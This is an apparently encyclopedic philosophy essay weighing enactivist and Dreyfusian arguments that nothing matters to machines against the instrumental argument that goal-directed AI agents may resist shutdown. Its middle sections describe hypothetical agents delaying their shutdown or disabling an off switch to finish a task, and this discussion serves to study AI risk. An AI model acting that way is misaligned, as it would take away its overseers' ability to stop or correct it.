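# Having something to lose and self-preservation as a means: two views of what makes an AI agent dangerous

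## The two arguments and where they meet

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI safety researchers disagree about what would make an artificial intelligence (AI) system dangerous, and part of the disagreement is about survival. Enactivism is an approach in cognitive science that treats thinking as something a living body does in keeping itself alive. Enactivists and the followers of Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, hold that things can matter only to a self that can perish, and that existing machines are not such selves. Others argue that a machine needs no such self to protect its own operation, because staying in operation helps to achieve almost any goal. This second view is central to the case for AI risk.

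An AI agent in 2026 is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) that plans and uses tools, such as a web browser or a memory store, over many steps. Its users often state the goal in ordinary language. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the tools let the agent pursue that goal with much less human oversight or help.

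### The stakes argument

A thermostat registers that a room is cold and turns on the heating. The cold is a problem for the people in the room. For the thermostat it is no problem at all, since the thermostat has nothing to lose by it. Enactivists and Dreyfus's followers think that even a very capable AI system is in the thermostat's position. Stakes, in their sense, are what a system stands to lose, for itself, if things go badly, and strictly speaking that means its own existence. Something matters to a system when it is significant to the system itself, and not only to whoever designed or uses it. The argument then has three steps:

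1. Things can matter only to a self that can perish.
2. Present AI systems are not selves of that kind.
3. So nothing matters to present AI systems.

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. The first premise states only a necessary condition. A sandcastle can perish too, but nobody thinks the tide matters to it, so the argument also depends on what makes something a self. Enactivists base their answer on organisms, drawing on Hans Jonas's philosophy of life and the biological idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's parts decay unless the cell's own activity keeps renewing them, a condition enactivists call precariousness. Dreyfus's followers base their answer on human life and what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called care. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, explains care as the involvement through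 which people and projects come to matter to someone at all. He distinguishes it from affection and from moral goodness, remarking that drug cartels care about their operation as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its own. Dreyfus's student John Haugeland had this sense of care in mind when he complained that computers "don't give a damn".

One objection to the second premise is that AI systems can perish, since hardware burns out and a company can delete a model, and that an engineer can give a model a body by putting it in a robot. *Enaction for QBists* (2024), an account of enactivism for physicists who favour a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics, answers the point about robots by saying that a robot is an object, whereas a living body makes and remakes itself through its own actions. An enactivist could say much the same about deletion, because technicians and power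 stations keep a model running, and nothing the model does in writing code or answering a question renews the parts it runs on.

The premise is about present systems, though, and its defenders differ on how far it extends to future ones. A footnote in *Enaction for QBists* leaves the door to AI open "just a crack". *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) goes further and proposes building some of the missing conditions into artificial agents, so that their own state would matter to them because of how they persist, not because a designer had imposed that value.

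### The instrumental argument

Someone who has promised to deliver a parcel has a reason to keep the van on the road, whatever they feel about vans. An agent with a task stands in much the same relation to its own operation. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, puts the point in engineering terms: the system needs no feelings and no wish to live, because a system that is off cannot finish what someone has asked it to do. In steps:

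1. A capable agent pursues some goal.
2. Shutdown usually prevents the agent from achieving that goal.
3. So the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

The standard form of the argument comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same instrumental goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists acquiring resources and resisting interference as such goals, alongside self-preservation.

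The words "usually" and "reason" limit what the argument proves. "Usually" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to turn itself off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes this case but sets it aside as irrelevant to most real systems. "Reason" allows for an agent that does not notice the reason, cannot act on it, or has a stronger reason to comply. So the argument does not imply that every AI system will protect itself, as Chin notes, and it gives no estimate of how many will. On the empirical question, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies relevant to loss of control, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". This label grades the quality and direction of the evidence rather than estimating how probable self-preservation is.

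In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that the worry about power-seeking machines requires AI systems to have goals of some kind, but not to become conscious, to be persons, or to have humanlike beliefs and desires. They think the assumption that AI systems will have goals may deserve more scrutiny than it has had. They cite Joseph Carlsmith for the view that developers will build goal-directed systems because they are so useful, or will get them by accident in training. They cite Eric Drexler for the opposite view, that people can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense and that doing so would be better. An enactivist doubts instead whether the word "goal" means the same thing when applied to a machine.

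### Goals and self-preservation

The two literatures use the word "goal" differently. A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards as circumstances change, regardless of what, if anything, the system experiences. A test for such a goal is to put obstacles in the system's way. For example, an agent whose task is to make a program pass its tests will try another repair if the first fails, and if a file is missing, it will look for a copy or write a replacement. Systems can meet this definition to different degrees. A thermostat barely meets it, because it has only one response to one kind of disturbance.

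An intrinsic goal arises from a system's own organisation and matters to that system. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm works towards a target function that comes from outside. An algorithm can still have a very stable behavioural goal.

Whether a goal is final or instrumental is a separate question from whether it is intrinsic. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve something else. "Final" describes a goal's place in a chain of means and ends, while "intrinsic" describes where the goal comes from and whether it matters to its owner. For example, winning is a chess program's final goal because it serves no further goal of the program, but a programmer put that goal there, so on Jaeger's account it is not intrinsic.

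Self-preservation divides in a similar way. Intrinsic self-preservation is acting to continue existing as an end in itself, or as part of what the system is. Instrumental self-preservation is acting to stay in operation only because this helps to achieve another goal. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives formal definitions for both. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule that picks an action in each situation, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. An agent with survival as its final goal follows the policy

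$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 at every step at which the agent still exists and 0 afterwards. An agent that survives only as a means follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, for example a point for each test the program passes. Survival appears nowhere in the second formula. But an agent that is off earns no reward, so the policy with the highest expected total will often be one that keeps the agent running. If reward happened to arrive in equal amounts at every step of operation, the two formulas would recommend the same policy.

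Altman therefore holds that we cannot reliably tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them. He proposes a statistical measure computed from records of an agent's behaviour. He has tested it mainly on small simulated grid worlds, so his results do not yet establish anything about language-model agents.

His first formula also shows how easily an agent can be given survival as a final goal. A programmer can write that objective into a toy simulation in an afternoon, and the simulated agent will then avoid its own end for no further purpose. An enactivist will still say that the agent has nothing at stake, because the programmer supplied the objective and the agent's activity does not produce or sustain the agent. In enactivist writing, intrinsic self-preservation has a stronger meaning, which is that a system's own activity keeps it in existence.

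### Phenomenology and felt experience

"Phenomenology" and "phenomenal consciousness" are also easy to confuse. Phenomenology is a philosophical tradition that Edmund Husserl founded in Germany around 1900 and that Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty carried on. It describes how things appear to someone who is involved with them, such as a hammer as something to use or a deadline as something to dread. Dreyfus's criticism of AI is phenomenological in this sense, and so is much of enactivism. Phenomenal consciousness is a term from a different debate, in the philosophy of mind, and means felt experience, such as the way a toothache hurts. But "phenomenological" can also refer to felt experience. Bostrom uses it this way when he objects to calling instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests a "phenomenological tug", meaning a felt pull.

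An argument about stakes need not be an argument about felt experience. Many enactivists would say that nutrients matter to a single cell, and one can accept that without deciding whether the cell feels anything. Conversely, a philosopher who thinks the right computation is enough for experience could hold that some computer has experiences but nothing to lose. Some authors combine the two issues. *Enaction for QBists* denies in a single sentence both that a disembodied AI can have experiences and that it can think or understand. These are separate claims, and the stakes argument needs only that nothing is significant to the machine. Rousse's account of care fits this, since it treats care as a structure of involvement and a set of skills rather than a feeling.

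### The bridging premise

As stated, the two arguments do not contradict each other. The stakes argument concludes with a claim about what matters to AI systems, but no step of the instrumental argument depends on anything mattering to them. The instrumental argument applies to any system that has a goal, and a behavioural goal is enough.

All six steps can be true together in one imaginary case. A company sets an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight. Halfway through, the agent finds a note scheduling its own shutdown for midnight. Even if the enactivist is right that the agent is not a self, and that neither the records nor its own continuation matters to it, the agent is still steering towards a finished transfer. Shutdown at midnight would prevent that, and delaying the shutdown would be a way to finish.

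Someone can deny that machines have minds and still think they are dangerous. Aeon's *Can computers think?*, an essay against "bogus claims about machine minds", acknowledges the technology's dangers. The acknowledgement is general, though, and does not imply that a machine might resist its operators.

A conflict arises only if one adds a further claim, which belongs to neither argument:

*A system to which nothing matters cannot pursue goals dangerously.*

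The bridging premise is that if nothing matters to a system, it cannot pursue goals dangerously, meaning in ways that harm people or defeat their attempts to correct or stop it. The conclusion of the stakes argument is that nothing matters to any present AI system. Together, these imply that no present AI system can pursue goals dangerously, so an argument about the nature of minds becomes a reassurance about safety. Without the bridging premise, an enactivist and a researcher who worries about AI risk can each accept the other's conclusion. The rest of the dispute is about whether the premise is true.

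This claim may be right as a matter of meaning, if only intrinsic goals count as real goals and a machine "pursues" a goal only as a river "seeks" the sea. But that does little to reduce the danger, because the instrumental argument can be restated with "behavioural goal" throughout. Instead of "has a reason to avoid shutdown", it would say that the machine "is more likely to reach the outcome if it avoids shutdown, and may find that route if it is good at finding routes". The company with the half-moved records has the same problem under either description.

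A more serious defence is that a system to which nothing matters may be bad at open-ended action, because it cannot tell what is relevant when circumstances change, and an agent that cannot keep pursuing a goal will not defend it. Redefining "goal" does not answer this argument, because it is a claim about what machines without stakes can do. The behaviour of actual agents is evidence for or against that claim.

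The same behaviour bears much less directly on the stakes argument. Suppose an agent disables its off switch to finish a job, and people are harmed as a result. Anyone who had accepted both the stakes argument and the bridging premise would have to give up one of them, but the incident alone would not be enough to tell them which. They could conclude either that something matters to the agent after all, or that nothing does and having nothing at stake was never a protection. An agent that always let people switch it off would be no easier to interpret, since its developers might have trained it to comply.

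## Why enactivists tie meaning to a life that can end

The stakes argument starts from the premise that things can matter only to a self that can perish. Enactivists take this premise from the philosophy of biology, and one of their standard examples is a bacterium in sugary water. The cell tumbles until it happens to point toward more sugar, then swims straight ahead. Its movement changes what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves, and it ends up where the sugar is most concentrated. An engineer could build a small wheeled robot that follows the same rule with a sugar sensor and two motors. Enactivists hold that the sugar matters to the bacterium but not to the robot. Since the two move in the same way, the difference must lie in something other than movement.

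### Jonas on metabolism

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, looked for the difference in metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he starts from the fact that an organism constantly replaces its matter. Atoms leave a bacterium and others take their place, so the cell is not identical with any particular collection of atoms. In that respect it is freer than a stone, which is the matter it consists of. But the cell keeps this freedom only while new matter and energy arrive. Jonas called this "needful freedom". If the exchange stops for good, the cell is dead, even if every atom is still in place.

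A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism, Jonas wrote, has to keep going because "to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, describe this as the difference between "being by being" and "being by doing". If the sugar robot's battery goes flat, it will still be the same robot when someone recharges it next week. Jonas's description fits an actively living cell better than a dormant spore, since some bacteria can survive for years as spores with their metabolism almost at a standstill.

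Jonas also discussed a torpedo that senses a ship, steers towards it, and corrects its course when the ship turns. He thought that sensing and moving were not enough to give the torpedo a purpose of its own, because there also has to be a centre of "concern" between them, and the minimum concern is to go on existing. An organism has this concern because its existence is always at risk and depends on what it does, so events can be good or bad for it. The torpedo has no such concern, but it can still sink the ship, which Jonas's argument does not deny.

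### From autopoiesis to natural purposes

Concern is hard to observe in a cell. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly what a living cell does, which they called autopoiesis, and in 1974 they and Ricardo Uribe published a simple computer model of it. By the definition Varela later used, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and destroy components. The components keep regenerating the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In the bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

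Immanuel Kant noticed this kind of circle in the eighteenth century. He called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning something that is both cause and effect of itself. The parts of a tree produce and maintain one another, whereas the parts of a watch exist for one another's sake but don't make one another. Kant nevertheless thought that we can only speak of organisms *as if* they had purposes. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela used autopoiesis to argue that organisms really do have them. In their view, each process in a cell is both a cause and an effect of the others, so each is also both a means and an end. All the processes serve the cell's continued existence, and that end belongs to the cell itself because no designer supplied it.

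Sucrose is a nutrient only in relation to a metabolism that can break it down and use it to keep rebuilding a cell. Its structure alone doesn't make it a nutrient, since the molecule is the same in a sterile test tube as it is next to a bacterium. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism responds to its surroundings according to what they mean for its survival.

### Adaptivity

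Autopoiesis by itself does not explain why the bacterium should swim anywhere. A system either produces itself or does not, so the only norm autopoiesis provides is survival. By that norm, a cell with plenty of sugar is no better off than a cell with little, as long as both are alive. Even death has no significance for the cell, because the cell no longer exists once it has died. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out this gap in 2005 and proposed a further property, adaptivity, to fill it.

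He begins with the range of conditions and internal states that a system can survive, its viability set. The set has limits, which may shift over time. A cell that is merely robust survives anywhere inside the limits but does nothing about where it is heading. An adaptive cell, when it is close enough to a limit, distinguishes changes that are taking it towards the limit from changes that are taking it away, and acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones. To put this in symbols, let $m(t)$ be the cell's margin at time $t$, meaning the distance between its present state and the nearest limit, so that the cell dies when $m = 0$. The cell is in trouble when $m$ is small and

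$$\frac{dm}{dt} < 0.$$

When $m$ is falling, an adaptive cell changes its own state, or its relation to its surroundings, so that $m$ stops falling before it reaches zero.

Suppose the bacterium's reserves will last ten more minutes where it is. They will last longer if it swims up the gradient and run out sooner if it drifts down. This gives "better" and "worse" a meaning for the cell, even though it is alive in either case. As Froese and Ziemke explain, the cell only needs to register how hard its own regulation has to work. It doesn't need an inner picture of the water around it.

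Suppose an experimenter replaces the sugar with a chemical that triggers the same receptors but that the cell cannot digest. The bacterium swims up the gradient as before and starves, even though its steering works perfectly. An enactivist can still say that something has gone wrong by the cell's own standard, because that standard comes from its metabolism and not from its steering. But the example also shows that an organism can reach its behavioural goal without meeting its metabolic needs.

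### The same movement on wheels

The wheeled robot also has a behavioural goal, but enactivists hold that it has no standard of its own by which reaching the sugar would be a success. Labelling its parts differently does not give it one. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs that are supposed to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but they mean hunger and thirst only to an observer.

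A harder case would be a robot powered by a sugar fuel cell instead of a battery. It would stop moving if it failed to find sugar. But its wheels, chassis and circuits would last just as well without sugar, and burning it would not repair or replace any of them, so the robot, unlike the bacterium, would not need sugar to exist.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argue that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic. They imagine a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off the edge, and they count it as cognitive if it uses what it senses to meet these constraints. Froese and Ziemke reply by adding an arbitrary constraint, that the robot must also stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although the crossing matters only to the experimenter. This reply is convincing for the middle line but less so for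 the edge, since a fall could smash the robot. To explain why the edge is also somebody else's constraint, Froese and Ziemke have to rely on the point that the robot does nothing to create or maintain itself.

Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy, of which the robot has only the first. A system has behavioural autonomy if its behaviour is independent of the experimenter in some relevant way, as when a robot vacuum cleaner finds its own route round the furniture. It has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains its own identity under precarious conditions. An AI agent that works through the night without supervision has a good deal of behavioural autonomy. Working alone for longer would not give it constitutive autonomy, which depends on what keeps the agent in existence.

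In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) suggest what amounts to a test for "precarious" processes. A process is precarious if it runs down when it is taken out of the network it belongs to, even though the physical conditions otherwise stay the same. The reactions that build a bacterium's membrane, for example, soon stop if the cell bursts. By contrast, the file that holds a language model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) stays intact on a disk while nothing is running.

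Froese and Ziemke turn these ideas into two requirements for what they call enactive AI:

- Constitutive autonomy is necessary for a system to have purposes of its own.
- Adaptivity is necessary for sense-making, that is, for things to be better or worse from the system's point of view.

They do not claim that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are together sufficient. To meet both requirements, a system must generate its own identity, at some level of description, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. An engineer can build a limited form of adaptivity by choosing the limit and studying how a robot stays within it. They call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI, because the system has not generated for itself anything the engineer specifies directly. The engineer therefore has to design an environment in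 which an agent might form.

Evolutionary robotics, which breeds robot controllers by repeated selection inside a computer, does not avoid the problem, because the programmer has to specify in advance what counts as an individual. Froese and Di Paolo proposed instead using selection to improve a medium in which an individual might form without a programmer specifying it. Their model did not meet all the criteria for constitutive autonomy, but they presented it as a sign that the method had potential.

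None of these authors says that robots without constitutive autonomy must perform badly. Froese and Ziemke grant that engineers can already build agents that behave in "a robust and flexible manner under changing real-world conditions", and add that an engineer may have no reason to care about what these agents lack. Di Paolo and Iizuka likewise say that mobile robots with simple controllers perform robustly, although the goals are the designer's. These concessions count against the bridging premise, the claim that a system to which nothing matters cannot pursue goals dangerously. An enactivist who accepts that a robot can keep heading for a target through a noisy, changing world has already accepted most of what a behavioural goal requires.

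Froese and Ziemke expect constitutive autonomy to bring a practical advantage. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said in the 1990s that living systems were considerably more robust and flexible than any artificial system. An ordinary self-regulating device protects a few variables, such as temperature, but not the mechanism that regulates them, while a cell maintains that mechanism too. They also think a system with constitutive autonomy would be better at acting appropriately in context, because it would not have to work out separately which facts were relevant. If they are right, machines without stakes should be more brittle than organisms, though they could still do harm before they break.

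### Does precariousness make things matter?

The argument so far is that a bacterium keeps itself in existence and a robot does not. The next step, the inference that things matter to a being whose existence is precarious, is the most disputed part of enactivism. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that it does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. Jonas was also cautious, writing that "we impute concern" to a being that exists by constantly regenerating itself.

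Enactivists support the step by appealing to our own case. We know from experience that things matter to us, and we see other animals act as though things matter to them. Di Paolo and Iizuka, following Jonas, say that we can know life because we are alive ourselves. They argue that our experience of having purposes is as reliable and repeatable as our experience of a physical world that obeys laws, so we have no good reason to call one real and the other an illusion. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks physics has shown that nobody has purposes, but it is weaker as an argument about bacteria. People metabolise, but they also have brains, memories and languages, and we cannot tell from our own experience which of these makes things matter to us.

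A deeper objection comes from within the tradition. Maturana never drew the conclusions about meaning that Varela and later enactivists drew from autopoiesis. On his view, what happens in any system depends on that system's own structure. Pressing a button on a tape recorder starts it playing, but the recorder's structure determines how it plays. The bacterium and the robot are both self-determined in this sense, so self-determination cannot distinguish them.

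Maturana also holds that the circular organisation of a living thing is not directed at anything. The bacterium's sensing leads to movement, and its movement through the water leads to more sensing. This circle has no beginning or end, and no part of it is the goal of the rest. We describe the cell as seeking sugar because we are watching from outside and can see the sugar. Critics who side with Maturana therefore accept the biology but reject what they call the "existential" reading of it, the language of selves, concerns and meaningful worlds that enactivism inherited from Jonas and, through him, from Heidegger.

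The critics' best example is a candle. The heat of the flame melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the heat turns it into vapour, which burns and keeps the flame hot. This process is circular and keeps itself going. It is also selective, because the flame needs the oxygen in the air but not the argon. But nobody thinks oxygen means anything to the flame. The critics conclude that neither circular organisation nor selective dependence on the environment gives a system purposes. If enactivists think the combination does, they need to explain how.

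Enactivists can reply that a candle flame differs from a living thing in at least two ways. First, it lacks adaptivity. As the oxygen runs low, the flame shrinks and goes out without doing anything to find more, whereas a bacterium that is running out of sugar changes how it swims. Second, the flame makes neither its wax nor its wick. Di Paolo and Iizuka had already noted that a self-sustaining cycle of chemical reactions can be circular in the required sense without giving us grounds to speak of behaviour or agency, and they thought that building a distinct physical body was part of what was missing. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw a similar distinction in *A Matter of Time*, a theory of biological agency. They say that a flame, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. An autonomous system regenerates the structures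 that channel its own processes, as a cell does with its membrane, while a candle flame depends on a wick that the candle-maker put in.

These replies separate the bacterium from the candle. Whether they show that anything matters to the bacterium depends on what "matters" means. If "sugar matters to the bacterium" means only that sugar helps a self-producing, self-regulating system to continue, the claim is true, and even Maturana's defenders could accept it. But then "nothing matters to present AI systems" means little more than that those systems do not produce and maintain themselves. Few people would dispute that, and it doesn't directly tell us what the systems will do. If mattering involves something more, such as a point of view from which the sugar is welcome, the enactivist needs another argument, and Froese and Ziemke concede in their footnote that there is no proof.

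The stakes argument also needs the claim that things can matter only to a being whose life is precarious. Even if a precarious life is enough to make things matter to a being, it doesn't follow that nothing else could. Enactivists compare organisms, to which they think things matter, with robots, to which they think nothing does, and they attribute the difference to self-production. But organisms also differed from the robots of 2009 in many other ways.

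### Autonomy without metabolism

Enactivists disagree about how much biology the premise requires. By the late 1970s Varela was unhappy that people applied "autopoiesis" to social institutions, and he introduced a more general idea, organisational closure. A system has it if its processes depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognisable unit, whatever they consist of. His examples included cells, immune systems, nervous systems and social systems. Di Paolo and Iizuka worded their definition of autonomy so that metabolism is not the only way to satisfy it. They think artificial autonomy may be possible without a fully autopoietic system.

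The nervous system is the most developed example. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno have argued that metabolism builds and feeds the nervous system but interferes very little with its moment-to-moment activity. Patterns of neural activity and behaviour could therefore form a unit of their own. Its norms would appear when an animal's behaviour helps to keep the whole unit stable. On this account, a way of behaving could perish, as well as a body. A habit, for example, lasts only if its owner keeps practising it.

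Moreno and his colleagues in San Sebastián do not think this opens the way to agency in software. They argue that the most basic form of autonomy needs chemistry, because molecules are active by themselves and can combine into new kinds of activity, while the elements of a computer simulation are inert. Froese and Di Paolo reply that this argument applies to metabolism, which is only one kind of constitutive autonomy, and leaves open whether the other kinds need chemistry. Researchers also disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing, or would only represent such a system, as a model of a storm represents rain without producing any.

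The second premise of the stakes argument is that present AI systems are not selves of the relevant kind. If autonomy has to be metabolic, this premise holds for any machine that is not in effect alive. Otherwise, it is a claim about how today's systems are organised, and it could become false.

### Enactive AI in 2026

Recent work describes the gap between machines and organisms more precisely but has not closed it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) want AI researchers to take up more enactivist ideas. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The paper distinguishes between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and where the standard of evaluation comes from.

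Rafiee and Sutton find that kinds of AI differ in their ability to evaluate themselves. A system that learns from examples labelled by people cannot tell whether its answer is right until someone supplies the label. A thermostat-like controller can register at each moment how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner can go further and judge from what followed whether a course of action was worth taking. If the sugar robot learned in this way, it could come to accept a long detour away from the sugar because the detour led to a better result in the end. Rafiee and Sutton class language models with the systems that cannot evaluate their own outputs, because they learn by imitating human text. But developers now normally follow that imitation with a stage of reinforcement learning.

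In all these systems, the standard comes from an engineer, who decides, for example, what earns the sugar robot its points. Some methods reduce this dependence. A system rewarded for getting better at predicting what will happen may find objectives that nobody listed, but an engineer still chose to reward prediction. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense, with norms that arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized".

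They also ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest that it might maintain its battery charge, its hardware or its learned competence. A robot that drives back to its charger maintains its battery charge, and a software agent that backs up its notes maintains something like its competence. Both would be preserving themselves in a loose sense, but neither would be constitutively autonomous.

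López-Díaz and Gershenson complain that enactivists have been weak on formal detail, and they try to make such questions measurable. They distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which enactivists often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on, and its precariousness then "grounds a minimal norm". It is goal-directed if it also tends towards states that keep it viable. It is an agent only if it anticipates, using its own internal organisation to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. On this scheme, a very simple cell could have a norm without being an agent.

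They treat the claim that a system is organisationally closed as a hypothesis that an experiment can count against. An experimenter disrupts a structure that the system supposedly maintains for itself and checks whether the system restores it, replaces it or works around it. One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns what they call interpreters, the structures that connect a signal to its effect, such as the chain of proteins between a bacterium's receptors and its means of swimming. As a first approximation,

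$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

where $W(i)$ is the importance of interpreter $i$ for the system's viability, $\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)$ is 1 if the system's own processes maintain that interpreter and 0 if they do not, and $\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)$ is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between signal and effect and 0 otherwise. The bacterium makes its own receptors and the proteins that relay their signals, so it should score close to 1. The wheeled robot should score 0, because a factory made the wiring between its sensor and its motors and the robot does nothing to maintain it. A follower of Maturana could accept both scores and still deny that the sugar matters to either of them.

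## Why Dreyfus and his students say computers do not care

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a program would translate the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure for a small child, and most other languages have different words for the two. A human translator chooses the playpen without noticing the choice, because boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens. A program could store the sizes of all these things, but it would also have to work out that size matters here. Context can also reverse the answer. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Pagondiotis's 2006 interview with Haugeland, discusses this example as a case of the problem of relevance. Haugeland calls AI's early results on the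 problem "never better than dismal".

Enactivists explain why things matter to an organism by looking at how it stays alive. Dreyfus came to the subject through the problem of relevance. He argued that computers cannot tell what is relevant because they lack the needs that allow people to do so.

### Needs and relevance

Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) is a reissue of his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* with a new introduction. He mainly criticized symbolic AI, in which programmers try to write down what a person knows as explicit facts and rules.

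Someone making dinner reaches for a knife and steps round the dog without ever thinking about the age of the floor tiles. On Dreyfus's account, what stands out in the kitchen depends on the task, the task serves a goal, and the goal comes from a need, such as hunger. The cook therefore doesn't have to search for the relevant facts. There is no end to the facts about a kitchen, and a program that starts with a list of them has to include or exclude each one in every calculation.

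Dreyfus admitted that people sometimes sort through isolated facts, as Sherlock Holmes does with clues. But Holmes is at home in London and knows what people there want and fear. Dreyfus thought a Martian who shared no human purposes would be as helpless on Earth as the computer.

The obvious remedy is to give the machine a list of objectives and their priorities, which programmers call a utility function. Satosi Watanabe, a pattern-recognition researcher whom Dreyfus quotes, thought that a person has values while a machine has only objectives, but that once someone has set an objective, "the machine can pursue it just as the man can". If Watanabe is right, a machine without values could still be dangerous.

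Dreyfus disagreed. He pointed out that explicit objectives had not been enough to organise even simple problem-solving programs, and that the programmers had quietly supplied the judgement about which steps were essential. He also thought that a list of objectives works differently from a human concern. The list has to be specific in advance, and the program uses it at set intervals to measure its progress. A concern becomes only as specific as the occasion requires, and it constantly affects what a person notices. For example, a parent on a crowded beach stays alert to their child's safety without periodically checking whether it is still a priority.

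This contrast fits the programs of Dreyfus's day better than later ones. Training a neural network adjusts connections throughout the network, so it need not use a separate list. In 1992, Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as a more plausible alternative to facts and rules.

Human needs, unlike a list, are also unsettled. In one of Dreyfus's examples, a man does not need a particular woman until he falls in love with her, and he then comes to see himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus concluded that a digital computer could never simulate such needs, because it only passes through a series of determinate states. This argument is weak because a determinate state can represent something unsettled. For example, a travel agent's file can record only that a customer wants to go "somewhere warm".

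### A body like ours

By the 2000s some AI researchers had taken Dreyfus's criticisms seriously, and in "Why Heideggerian AI Failed" (2007) he explained why he was still dissatisfied. Rodney Brooks's robots, for example, reacted to their surroundings without building an internal model of them. Dreyfus objected that the robots reacted to fixed features, so a thing could not become more or less important to them as circumstances changed. He saw more promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits learn smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out a carrot, its brain forms a pattern of activity that depends on what the smell means to the rabbit as well as on the chemicals in the air.

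A computer model of a rabbit's brain would still be unable to cope in an office, because rabbits and office workers care about different things. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could share our sense of what matters only if its makers included a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He did not think anyone would manage to build such a model.

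This requirement is about resembling human beings, and being mortal is not enough to meet it. The Martian may well be mortal and have a great deal to lose, but it is still helpless on Earth. So Dreyfus's argument, if it succeeds, shows that a creature needs roughly human purposes to find its way around the human world. It does not show that things can matter only to a self that can perish.

A program may also be able to learn second-hand what is relevant to people. Writers mention what matters to their readers and leave out nearly everything else, so a program that learns to continue human writing may pick up what human needs make relevant without having those needs.

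### Giving a damn

Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn comes from his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", which also describes a friend whose pet white rat used to follow her round the campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it bolted so high up the leg of her jeans that she could have crushed it by moving. Very sheepishly, she took her jeans down and rescued it, and the passers-by applauded. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on the essay, German has several equivalents of "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that a translator could choose correctly only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing. He argued that embarrassment makes sense only to a being whose self matters to it and can suffer in an awkward moment.

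He also told a joke about Lucifer. When asked why he was thrown out of heaven, Lucifer gets his friend to sit and praise him for hours. The friend gets bored and suggests taking turns, and Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. To find this funny, a reader has to recognise the temptation to pass off something terrible as a small slip.

Haugeland called this dependence on the reader "existential holism". Holism here means that people understand a piece of language only as part of a larger whole. For a chess move, the whole is the rules and the game so far. For an ambiguous sentence it may be common sense, and for a clue in a detective story it is the plot. For the rat story it includes the reader's own sense of being someone.

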